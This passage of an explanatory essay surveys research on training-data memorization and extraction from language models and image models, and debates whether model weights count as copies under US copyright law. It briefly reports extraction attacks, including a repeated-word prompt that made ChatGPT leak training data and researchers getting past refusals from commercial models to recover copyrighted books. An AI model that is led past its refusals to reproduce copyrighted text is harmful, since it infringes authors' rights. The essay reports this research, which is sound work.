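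In Cowen's example, the person doing the measuring supplies the article. To demonstrate the same problem, Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening lines of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which it had probably trained on, and then a parody they had just written, which began "Spice... The final seasoning...". It repeated both equally well, so its repetition of the *Star Trek* text was no evidence of memorization.

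Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors turn this kind of check into a general test. They measure the probability the model assigns to passages from the training data and to similar passages it can't have seen. The unseen passages show how well the model predicts text it hasn't memorized, and only a score above that level counts as evidence of memorization. For a false alarm rate of one percent, for example, a researcher sets the threshold at a score that only one percent of the unseen passages exceed.

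One test used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. It compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data with 5,000 from entries dated after the model's training ended. Given a 50-token prompt, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the later ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a single passage that turned out not to be new to the model. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorization, but a long exact match is hard to explain by prediction.

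For a novel, the best control is a later book by the same author. The researchers paired *The Hunger Games* with its prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1's training data ended. The prequel quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely seen, so they removed such quotations and used the most probable remaining passage as the threshold. Across four pairs of books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage with p = 0.001 is therefore at least a billion billion times more probable than any remaining passage in those unseen books.

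With thresholds this low, a passage can count as memorized and still be practically impossible to sample. At p = 10⁻²¹, a 95 percent chance of producing the passage at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore now call a passage "extractable" only if it meets the threshold and the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B, much of *The Da Vinci Code* meets only the first condition.

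The test is more reliable when the two sets of text are more closely matched. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher would have to compare the existing ones with mysteries by other writers and make a more cautious claim.

### In what sense a model is compression

Extraction probability also measures how well a model compresses a passage. Arithmetic coding, the usual scheme for compressing text with a language model, stores a passage with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. That is 70 bits at p = 10⁻²¹, 10 bits at p = 0.001, and less than a tenth of a bit at p = 0.95.

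The recipient needs the weights, the prompt and these extra bits to restore the passage. An unfamiliar passage requires many extra bits, but one the model has thoroughly memorized requires almost none, because the weights and the prompt already determine what comes next.

The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the web, comparing it to an image format that saves space by discarding detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that the blur is uneven, and that memorized passages are sharp or nearly so. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI, boasted that the makers of Stable Diffusion had "squished" its training images into one small file. The artists suing the company quote this as evidence that the file contains their pictures, but the remark doesn't show whether the model memorized the work of any particular artist, such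 as Sarah Andersen, one of the plaintiffs.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues used compression to estimate a model's total capacity. They trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Storing one sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no grammar or shared facts, so a model can't get better at predicting one by training on the others. If a sequence can be stored in 100 bits using the trained model, the other 604 must be in the weights. The researchers added up these savings and kept enlarging the dataset until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

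For a model with 70 billion weights, that would be 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues estimate at around seven terabytes, over 200 times as much. The model can therefore contain only a small part of its training data. But *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so 31.5 gigabytes is enough for more than 100,000 books of that length, even without compression.

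Lemley and Cooper warn against treating 3.6 bits as a general fact about language models, because it comes from small models in very special conditions. The largest model in the random-text experiments had 20 million weights, 3,500 times fewer than Llama 3.1 70B, and those models had only the sequences to learn. A commercial model also uses its capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it can do.

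Other methods give different estimates. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about two bits per weight for artificial facts that a model was trained on 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of two to four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris's method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits. Even at that rate, 70 billion weights could hold seven gigabytes, or about 26,000 books the length of *Gatsby*.

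Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text that they had carefully deduplicated. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. This suggests that little of a typical passage can be extracted from such a model if the passage appears only once in the training data. The result is weaker evidence about a famous novel, which may appear in the training data many times, in several editions and many quotations.

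### Whether extraction shows that the text is in the weights

Most researchers in the field infer from extraction that a model has stored training data. Nicholas Carlini, who has led several of the best-known extraction studies, holds that if a model outputs a long and distinctive piece of its training data, it must have stored that piece somewhere. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv and colleagues agree that weights encode information about the training data, but object to calling that information a "copy". They argue that weights differ from a PDF file because standard software can open any PDF, whereas an extraction attack is unreliable and relies on prior knowledge. For instance, researchers extract passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book.

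Extraction has been compared to brain scanning. Scientists have used recordings of people's brain activity to reconstruct pictures those people were looking at, so the recordings contain information about the pictures. This doesn't show that the brain contains copies of them. The reconstruction software had been trained on natural images, and it filled in whatever the recordings lacked.

Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison gets the source of the recovered material wrong. In the brain experiments, a second system produces the picture, whereas in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. The prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible but does not supply that text, and a sound experiment checks that it doesn't.

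They have the better argument on this point. The 50 tokens of *Gatsby* in the prompt do not contain the next 50, and if the prompt were enough to guess them, the model would score just as well on books it had not seen in training. The prompt is an even less plausible source when a short snippet leads a model to produce nearly a whole book, as with the first *Harry Potter*.

Haviv and colleagues also argue that a user who prompts a model acts deliberately, and they cite a ruling that cable subscribers, not the cable company, made the recordings when the subscribers chose which programmes to record. This argument may help a developer with liability for outputs, but it helps less with the weights, because the developer chose to train the model.

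Their other examples are about what should count as a copy, so better measurements can't refute them. They accept that a model can contain copies, and give the example of a simple algorithm whose parameters are the training data itself. But they say that an encrypted PDF, which has all the information in the original, is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key. A passage with an extraction probability of 10⁻²¹ is quite like the encrypted PDF, at least until someone finds a better extraction method. A novel that a model outputs when someone types its opening words is much less like it, because anyone who has seen the first page can extract the novel.

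## What experiments have extracted from trained models

Few books are as easy to extract from a model as the first *Harry Potter*. Researchers have tested a few hundred others, along with encyclopedia entries, news articles and pictures, and have recovered anywhere from almost the whole work to none of it.

### Early extraction studies

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, obtained near-copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted gigabytes of training data from models such as Pythia, GPT-Neo and Falcon. When they asked ChatGPT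 to repeat a single word endlessly, it output training data at about 150 times its usual rate. These and related studies found that a model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data, and that larger models generally memorize more than smaller ones.

Studies of memorization have usually reported averages, such as the share of randomly chosen training passages that a model completes correctly. These averages are low, and AI companies facing infringement suits have relied on them to call memorization a rare bug. But an average is little help to a particular author, because a model that memorized one book completely and thousands of others not at all would still have an average close to zero.

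### Books in open-weight models

For this reason, Cooper and colleagues measured books one at a time. They took the books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta has acknowledged using to train its first Llama models. The first version of their study, in May 2025, covered 56 books, picked deliberately to include books from Kadrey's lawsuit, popular novels and some academic works. The current version covers 200 books, some chosen at random, and 14 models. Several of the models come from Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek, and it is unknown whether their training data included Books3.

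With 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, the researchers estimated how much of each book a model would reproduce word for word at a given extraction probability. The first version gave these figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*:

| Model | Book | Share of book at 0.75 or more | At 0.5 or more | At 0.01 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 15.10% | 42.42% | 91.14% |
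| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 1.69% | 4.40% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.34% |

Articles such as Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* brought the 42 percent figure to a wider public. Lemley, who co-wrote the study, told the publication that the team had expected about one or two percent.

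The current version of the study gives 96.3 percent for the same book and model because it uses a lower cut-off. The 42 percent figure covers text that the model would reproduce in at least half of attempts, while the 96.3 percent figure covers text that it would reproduce in at least one in a thousand. The first version already reported 91 percent at a cut-off of one in a hundred. Anyone who cites one of these figures should therefore give its cut-off, although even a rate of one in a thousand is far above what chance would explain, judging by control tests on unseen novels.

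In a novel of 90,000 words, 0.13 percent is about 120 words, so the *Sandman Slim* result is about a paragraph of text, which may not be Kadrey's prose. For some other little-memorized books, such as the play *M. Butterfly*, the copyright notice was almost the only text extracted from any model.

Most of the 200 books look like *M. Butterfly*, although the two largest Llama 3 models in the study often yield a few substantive passages even from these. Others fall in between. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 percent. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

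None of these tests is a practical way to get a book for free, because the person running them needs the book's text for the prompts and, for a passage near the cut-off, would have to pick the right continuation out of a thousand. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to recover *Harry Potter* in one go. They gave Llama 3.1 70B six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used a deterministic decoding rule. The program then fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt, so that after a while the prompt contained nothing the researchers had copied from the book. The only other help they gave was a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

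The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested, but it shows that a language model can reproduce more than short fragments of a work.

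### Nearly exact copies

Counting only exact matches understates how much training text a model can reproduce. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts near-verbatim matches. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact text, but at least a 72 percent chance of producing a near-verbatim version.

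They then ran three sizes of Llama 2 on *Gatsby*. The number of extractable passages rose from 240 for the model with 7 billion weights to 535 for 13 billion and 4,324 for 70 billion. Those 4,324 are about 39 percent of all the passages they tested, and 1,606 of them would have failed a test for exact text.

For 1,289 of these passages, the exact text had a probability of zero. This can happen because the decoding rule allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which sometimes excluded the book's next token. The differences between the model's version and the book's were often trivial. In one such passage, the model put a space after a dash where the book had none. The model had about a 78 percent chance of producing a near-verbatim version of that passage, but an exact-match test would have classified the passage as not extractable.

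The choice of method made a similar difference on Wikipedia. Using 10,000 passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the researchers compared four ways of counting:

| Method | Share of passages extracted |
|---|---|
| One greedy attempt, exact match | 0.61% |
| One greedy attempt, near-verbatim match | 1.62% |
| Extraction probability of at least 0.001, exact match | 1.42% |
| Extraction probability of at least 0.001, near-verbatim match | 2.57% |

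Earlier studies usually used the test in the first row, which finds less than a quarter of what the newest method finds. The newest method's rate stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so coincidental matches do not explain why it finds more. Even 2.57 percent is a lower bound, because the search can drop a memorized continuation before reaching its end.

### Commercial models

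Results for open-weight models do not automatically carry over to commercial products, whose developers train them to refuse some requests and add filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such products in August and September 2025. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them still under US copyright, and mostly chose ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. They counted only matching passages of at least 100 words that came out in the right order. For the first *Harry Potter* book, they obtained the following:

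| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked to continue the book, while the researchers had to get past refusals from the other two models. This difference may matter in court, because a developer can more easily blame a user who had to defeat a safeguard first.

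The table can't be used to rank the four models by how much they have memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report the most successful run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but this doesn't show that its weights lack the rest, and a more intensive procedure recovered more text from it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced over 94 percent of George Orwell's *1984*, which is under copyright in the United States, and of *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are not. It produced at least 32 percent of each of three more books. But most combinations of book and model yielded 10 percent or less, and none of the four models could begin reproducing Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. As a control, the researchers tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and extracted none of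 it.

The study extracted only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, but that is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's extraction rate for the same book was zero, although the model wrote pages about the same characters in the same scene. The study rightly doesn't count those pages as extraction, because the wording was the model's own. An author might still object to them as an unauthorized adaptation.

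Further training can also lead models to reproduce books they have memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that commercial models trained further on Haruki Murakami's novels produced verbatim passages from other authors' books, the longest more than 460 words.

The same paper's headline figure, that models can reproduce up to 85 or 90 percent of a book, is much less secure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the percentage. The measure counts matches as short as five words and pools them over 100 attempts for each excerpt. In addition, the prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a capable model could sometimes reassemble a phrase of the book from words in the prompt. Cooper, who co-wrote the studies of Llama and of the commercial models, adds that nobody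 ran the procedure on books that could not have been in the models' training data.

The paper's own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests on authors other than the one used for training, matches of five to nine words make up about 77 percent of the text counted as memorized. But the criticism matters less for some books. In the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o, matching passages of 50 words or more cover 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and chance or a summary can't plausibly explain matches that long.

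### Images and music

Images need a different test because a picture has no next word whose probability can be looked up. Carlini and Hayes's team chose the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, as the ones most likely to be memorized. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly identical pictures. They found about a hundred memorized images, or roughly 0.03 percent of those they tested.

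That is a very low rate, but it is hard to compare with the rates for text, because fifty tokens are a tiny part of a novel, whereas a near-copy of a photograph takes the whole work. A photographer whose picture is among the hundred has about as strong a case on the facts as J. K. Rowling has over Llama 3.1 70B. The result does little to help Sarah Andersen, who has conceded that close matches are unlikely.

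Much of the public evidence about music comes from lawsuits, such as the roughly 100 outputs that musicians supplied in their case against Suno. These examples can show that a model reproduces certain songs, but not how often it does so, because the plaintiffs searched for matches and did not report a rate over a fixed sample.

What counts as a match is also less clear for music. A song combines lyrics, a melody and a recorded performance, and a model might reproduce the melody in a new key with a different singer. A listener would notice this at once, but a method that looks for identical stretches of audio would miss it. Lyrics are easier to test because they are text, and they are likely candidates for memorization because they are short and appear on many websites. The Munich ruling against OpenAI in November 2025 concerned song lyrics, so that case has more in common with the book experiments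 than with the disputes over generated music.

### Why models memorize some works and not others

Repetition explains part of the pattern. The seven largest models in the book study, from several companies, had all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. A model can memorize these without training on the novel, so a few memorized lines are weak evidence that a developer used a pirated copy.

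Quotations don't explain the memorization of *Harry Potter* well, however. Lemley pointed out that if the text had come from quotations, the memorized parts should cluster around a few popular passages, but they run through almost the whole book. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, researchers searched two huge collections of web text for the passages they had extracted. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 books they tested were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library, so the models had probably trained on complete copies.

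It is still unclear why Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized so much more than its Llama 1 65B, a model of nearly the same size. Understanding AI notes that Meta trained the newer model on more than ten times as many tokens. Meta may have gone through Books3 several times to reach that total, or added websites that quote popular books at length. A change in the training method could also have accidentally increased memorization. Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, since Lemley says that only some popular books show it.

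A model doesn't necessarily memorize a book that is in its training data. Pythia 12B was trained on Books3, which includes *Harry Potter*, but memorized almost none of the novel. Its small size is one reason, but Llama 1 13B is about as small and memorized more. Larger models generally memorize more, though there are exceptions for single passages. Given the first half of a well-known sentence from *Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy being "careless people", Llama 1 30B completes it word for word about 35 percent of the time, while the larger Llama 1 65B does so only 21 percent of the time.

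Developers therefore have some control over memorization. The best-established method is deduplication, removing repeated text from the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data output memorized text about a tenth as often. This fits what Morris and colleagues found with deduplicated web text.

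Deduplication is harder for a famous novel than for a web page that a crawler saved twice. A program that deletes identical files will keep both the British and American editions of *Harry Potter*, as well as every review and fan site that quotes them. The developer has to search for overlapping passages and decide how much overlap is too much.

A more drastic option is to train mostly on text generated by other models. Microsoft did this with Phi 4, which showed little memorization of the books tested apart from some widely copied passages. Phi 4 is also fairly small, which may be part of the reason.

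Cooper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to shield openly released models from ruinous liability, but may be less willing to protect a developer who made choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately duplicating particular books in the training data.

### What the numbers support

The experiments support claims about a particular work in a particular model. Cooper and Grimmelmann recommend that such claims specify the type of prompt, the memorized output and the probability of getting it. "Given 50 tokens from *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B will produce the next 50 verbatim at least half the time, for 42 percent of the book" meets that standard. "Language models store the books they train on" and "language models only learn statistical patterns" are both too general to meet it.

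Plaintiffs often cite extraction research in their complaints as if it applied to their own works. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an alphabetical list of US states that researchers extracted from ChatGPT. Extracting that list is no evidence that ChatGPT has memorized anyone's novel.

Results can differ even among plaintiffs in one case. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized very little of most of the books in Kadrey's suit, but it has memorized substantial passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, also a plaintiff. The amount also varies among Coates's books. Cooper and colleagues conclude that claims about memorization are badly suited to class actions, in which one lawsuit decides the claims of many people. A US court normally allows a class action only if the members' claims raise largely the same questions, and here the central question has a different answer for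 each book.

Results can also change with each new model, as they did between Llama 1 and Llama 3. The models in these experiments all came out in 2025 or earlier, so an author who wants to sue over a 2026 model would need to test that model.

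## When memorized text makes the weights a copy in US law

If J. K. Rowling sued Meta in the United States over Llama 3.1 70B, she could show that the model generates nearly all of her first *Harry Potter* book from a few opening words. To win a claim that the weights themselves infringe, she would also have to show that they are a "copy" of the book under the Copyright Act and overcome any defence.

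### The statutory definition

Section 101 of the Act defines a copy as a material object that has a work "fixed" in it, whether by an existing method or by one that somebody invents later. Someone must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A work counts as fixed if its embodiment is stable enough to allow this "for a period of more than transitory duration". (For recorded sound, the Act uses a parallel term, "phonorecord".)

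Weights are numbers, not material objects, but the drive that stores them is a material object. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a drive that stores the film *Barbie*. People would ordinarily say that the drive contains a copy of the film, but legally the drive itself is the copy. One drive can be a copy of many works at once.

The weights also last long enough to count as fixed, since a weights file can sit on a drive for years. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the Ninth Circuit found fixation where software stayed in a computer's working memory long enough for a technician to diagnose errors. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, found no fixation where a cable company's buffer held each piece of a programme for no more than 1.2 seconds.

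Weights can be a copy of a novel even though nobody can read the novel in a list of 70 billion numbers. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player piano rolls were not copies of the music, because they were parts of a machine and people did not read them like sheet music. Congress brought piano rolls under copyright the next year, and the current definition of a copy continues that policy. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that a JPEG file also stores a picture as numbers, which describe a set of waves. For weights, the machine that recovers the text is a computer running the model with a decoding rule.

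Fixation is the difficult element. The Copyright Office reasons that weights are fixed because they are lists of numbers that don't change without further training. The file is stable, but the Act requires the work itself to be fixed, and a stable file does not embody every work that a computer can produce with it. Most of the disagreement is about when the weights embody a memorized work.

A mistake in the Act makes its wording less helpful. The Act treats a work as fixed only if the embodiment was made "by or under the authority of the author". Lemley and Cooper point out that, read literally, this means an unauthorized copy is not a copy, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have consistently ignored the problem. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges can't rely on plain meaning here and may have to consider policy and the purpose of the law. But the mistake affects only the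 authorization requirement, so the rest of the definition, including what counts as an embodiment, still limits what judges can do.

### Memorized works as copies

Cooper and Grimmelmann read the definition to mean that an object is a copy of a work if someone can reconstruct enough of the work from it, however the object stores the information. A model has memorized a text only if someone could reconstruct a substantial portion of the text from the model, so on this reading the model is a copy of any text it has memorized. They add that a copy does not necessarily infringe. The text may be out of copyright, for example, or the developer may have a licence.

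In May 2025 the Copyright Office came to much the same view, finding "a strong argument" that duplicating the weights implicates the reproduction right for memorized works. In its example, a user types the name of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz and Stable Diffusion generates a near-duplicate of a particular photograph of her. The prompt contains only a name, so the details of the picture must come from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the same example but note that the photographer has no copyright in the shape of Lotz's face or in her hairstyle, only in creative choices such as the lighting and framing.

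The Office's opinion does not bind the courts, and Lemley and Cooper observe that the Office cited no case for the view that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy.

One objection to this view is that weights differ from ordinary files. A computer can list the JPEGs in a folder and decode each one the same way every time, without further information from the user. Nobody can list the works in a model, and finding a prompt that makes the model reproduce a particular one may take skill. Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge this difference but answer that the Act does not require a copy to be searchable or to store each work separately.

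Another objection comes from section 503 of the Act, which lets courts impound infringing copies and, separately, the plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles used to make them. A developer could argue that a model is a tool for making copies, like a plate or mould, rather than a copy itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that these tools are usually copies too. For example, a court would be very unlikely to excuse someone for selling pirated photographs as negatives instead of prints.

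### Storage that communicates nothing

A second group of scholars would limit copyright to copies that communicate a work to people. Lemley and Cooper place Haviv and colleagues in this group, along with the law professor Oren Bracha for his article *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (2024). On this view, text encoded in the weights is not a copy that copyright covers, though an output that reproduces the text may be.

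A copy doesn't have to communicate the work to anyone, because the definition covers objects from which a work can be perceived, reproduced *or* communicated, and the possibility of reproduction is enough. Courts also protect unpublished letters, which their writers never meant for the public. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that an intermediate copy made while developing a product can infringe as much as a final one, although it excused Accolade's copying as fair use. The theory that copies must communicate does have some judicial support. In a 2013 case about a video-sharing website, the Ninth Circuit remarked that one is unlikely to infringe by "merely storing material that no one could access". According to the treatise writer Jay Dratler, the theory keeps returning however often courts reject it.

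Lemley and Cooper like the idea as policy but doubt that it is current US law. They would prefer Congress to delete "reproduced" from the definition, which would exclude models but still cover infringing outputs. They don't recommend asking Congress for this change, because they fear that lobbyists would make the Act worse.

### The functional test

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a position in between, holding that a model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Cooper and Grimmelmann also call their reading functional, but they count any method of reconstruction, however laborious.

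Lemley has represented AI developers in *Bartz*, *Andersen* and *Kadrey*, but the prediction does not wholly suit them, since it would make Llama 3.1 70B a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book.

### Hard examples

A JPEG is at least a partial copy under the definition, even though it discards some detail to save space and the picture on the screen never quite matches the original. A user only has to name the file to get the picture back. Compression and small errors therefore don't prevent a model's weights from being a copy.

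At the other extreme, Microsoft Word contains everything a person needs to produce all seven *Harry Potter* books. Lemley and Cooper say it would still be nonsensical to call Word a copy of them, because the user would have to type the books.

Many mathematicians expect that every finite string of digits appears somewhere in pi, including *Hamlet* in a numerical code. If the coded play is 300,000 digits long, a string of that length would typically first appear in random digits after about 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ digits. To find the play in pi, a reader would therefore need to know its position, a number about as long as the coded play itself.

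By this measure, the case of Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter* is much closer to that of the JPEG. Researchers gave the model six tokens and some chapter headings, and it produced a 304-page novel, so nearly all the information came from the weights.

Lemley and Cooper also consider games, such as *No Man's Sky*, that generate new planets as players reach them. They think a court would say that a planet is not in the game until a player reaches it, partly because the process involves randomness. But randomness can't be the whole explanation, because a game can compute each planet from a fixed starting number, so that every visitor finds the same one. A better reason is that the planet is not a copy of anything earlier. *Harry Potter* existed before Llama, and the model can generate it only because Meta trained on its text.

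Varying output does not rule out fixation either. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), the Second Circuit held that the display of an arcade game was fixed even though it changed with the player's moves, because many of the sights and sounds recurred in every game.

*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) gives developers only weak support. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, denied copyright to a garden because plants grow and change too much to be fixed. The case was about whether the garden qualified for protection, but the Act uses the same definition of fixation for infringement. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, since a gardener can largely reproduce a garden from a plan. Weights also differ from a garden because they stay exactly the same between runs, and any randomness comes from the decoding rule.

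The buffer decision in *Cartoon Network* is the closest precedent for a judge who wants to rule that models are never copies. Like model weights, the buffer held material that nobody perceived directly, in order to deliver something else. But it held each piece for only about a second, and Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that applying the decision to a file that lasts for years would extend current law.

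### Easy, rare and failed extraction

The views differ most clearly when applied to particular works:

| Work | If any memorization makes a copy | If ease of extraction decides | If only communication counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, nearly all extracted from a short prompt | Copy | Copy | No copy in the weights |
| A work that comes out only once in about 1,000 attempts | Copy | Probably no copy | No copy in the weights |
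| *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B, no recognizable prose extracted | Unknown | No copy, on current evidence | No copy in the weights |

For the second row, Lemley and Cooper picture the model as a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token continuations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the file can't be storing all of them. They argue that if the 999 attempts that produce something else are not in the file ready-made, it seems wrong to say that the one matching attempt is. In their view, the model has only the ingredients of the work.

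They then qualify this themselves, noting that the memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has one of one in 100 million. The experiments on unseen novels also count against the tree argument. A passage with an extraction probability of 0.001 is trillions of times more probable than the passages in those novels because the model trained on it, which it did not do with the other branches.

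There is a better argument for their conclusion. Suppose a novel has 120,000 tokens, or 2,400 passages of 50 tokens, and each passage has an extraction probability of 0.001 given the text before it. The chance of getting the whole novel in one run is 0.001²⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁷²⁰⁰. Someone could piece it together in about 2.4 million attempts, but only by checking each attempt against the book, which is close to copying the book by hand.

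This argument protects a developer less than it may seem to. Copying a few pages of a work can be enough to infringe. Deterministic methods can also often recover a near-verbatim version of a passage on the first try, even if random sampling produces it only about once in 1,000 tries. Lemley and Cooper would then treat the passage much as they treat *Harry Potter*. The second row covers works on which those methods fail, and it isn't clear how many there are.

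Lemley and Cooper see no copy of *Sandman Slim* in the weights "in any meaningful legal sense", at least with current extraction methods. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition leaves the question open, because a failed extraction doesn't prove that the text is absent.

### A test that changes with research

Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer under their test will depend partly on the state of extraction research. How serious this problem is depends on the role ease of extraction plays.

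Extracting memorized text could be evidence of what the weights contain. A new extraction method would reveal a copy that was already there, as new scanning methods revealed the writing in the Vesuvius scrolls. Courts often have to decide facts on incomplete evidence, and Cooper and Grimmelmann mention the usual tools for doing so, such as burdens of proof, expert analysis and findings that a court can reopen. This reading also fits the Copyright Act, which defines a "machine" to include machines developed later.

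Alternatively, whether the weights are a copy could depend on how easily the text can be extracted. A developer could then lawfully release a model in 2026, and the same file could become a copy in 2028 because somebody published a better extraction method. Developers would probably struggle to plan around such a rule.

Lemley and Cooper describe ease of generation as evidence that a work is latent in the model, but their conclusion makes it a necessary condition. Treating it as evidence is easier to defend. It also brings their view closer to Cooper and Grimmelmann's, because a one-in-1,000 result that is far above chance is also evidence of what the weights contain.

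The test also has no cut-off for "little effort". Researchers spent about $120 to extract nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting past its refusals. A judge might consider that little effort for most of a novel, or might not, because the paperback costs far less.

Developers would struggle to find out in advance which works their models copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, Cooper's team used more than a year of processor time to test Llama models on roughly 0.1 percent of the books in Books3. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take over a thousand years. A large company could spread the work over thousands of processors. But Books3 is a small part of Llama's training data, and the company would have to repeat the tests for every new model.

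A rule that every memorized work is a copy would share this last difficulty with the functional test. A developer would have even more works to look for, including some that no current method can find. Only a rule based on outputs would avoid the problem.

### What the 2024 Andersen order allowed

No US court has chosen between these views. The closest is the August 2024 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The artists had added a defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped train and distribute a version of Stable Diffusion. They made two claims about the finished model. The first, which the order calls the "Model Theory", was that the model was itself an infringing copy or derivative work. The second, the "Distribution Theory", was that giving people the model was equivalent to giving them the artists' pictures.

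Judge Orrick noted that both theories depend on whether the model contains the artists' protected works in some form. Runway objected that the artists had not identified any output substantially similar to their pictures. The artists relied on research papers, on Emad Mostaque's remarks about compression, and on images that imitated aspects of their work when users put their names in the prompt. Orrick thought this was enough for the claims to proceed and left the evidence for summary judgment, a later stage when a judge can decide a case without a trial.

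The order is a modest victory for the artists. Orrick wrote that he did not strictly need to address the two theories, because Runway had not challenged the separate claim about copying for training. The order still establishes that, in his court, a developer can't get a claim based on those theories dismissed just by pointing out that the weights are mathematical.

In a November 2026 article, Lemley and Cooper write that US courts have not yet addressed whether a model is a copy. The training cases concern other copies, which developers admit making and defend as fair use.

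### Trivial copying

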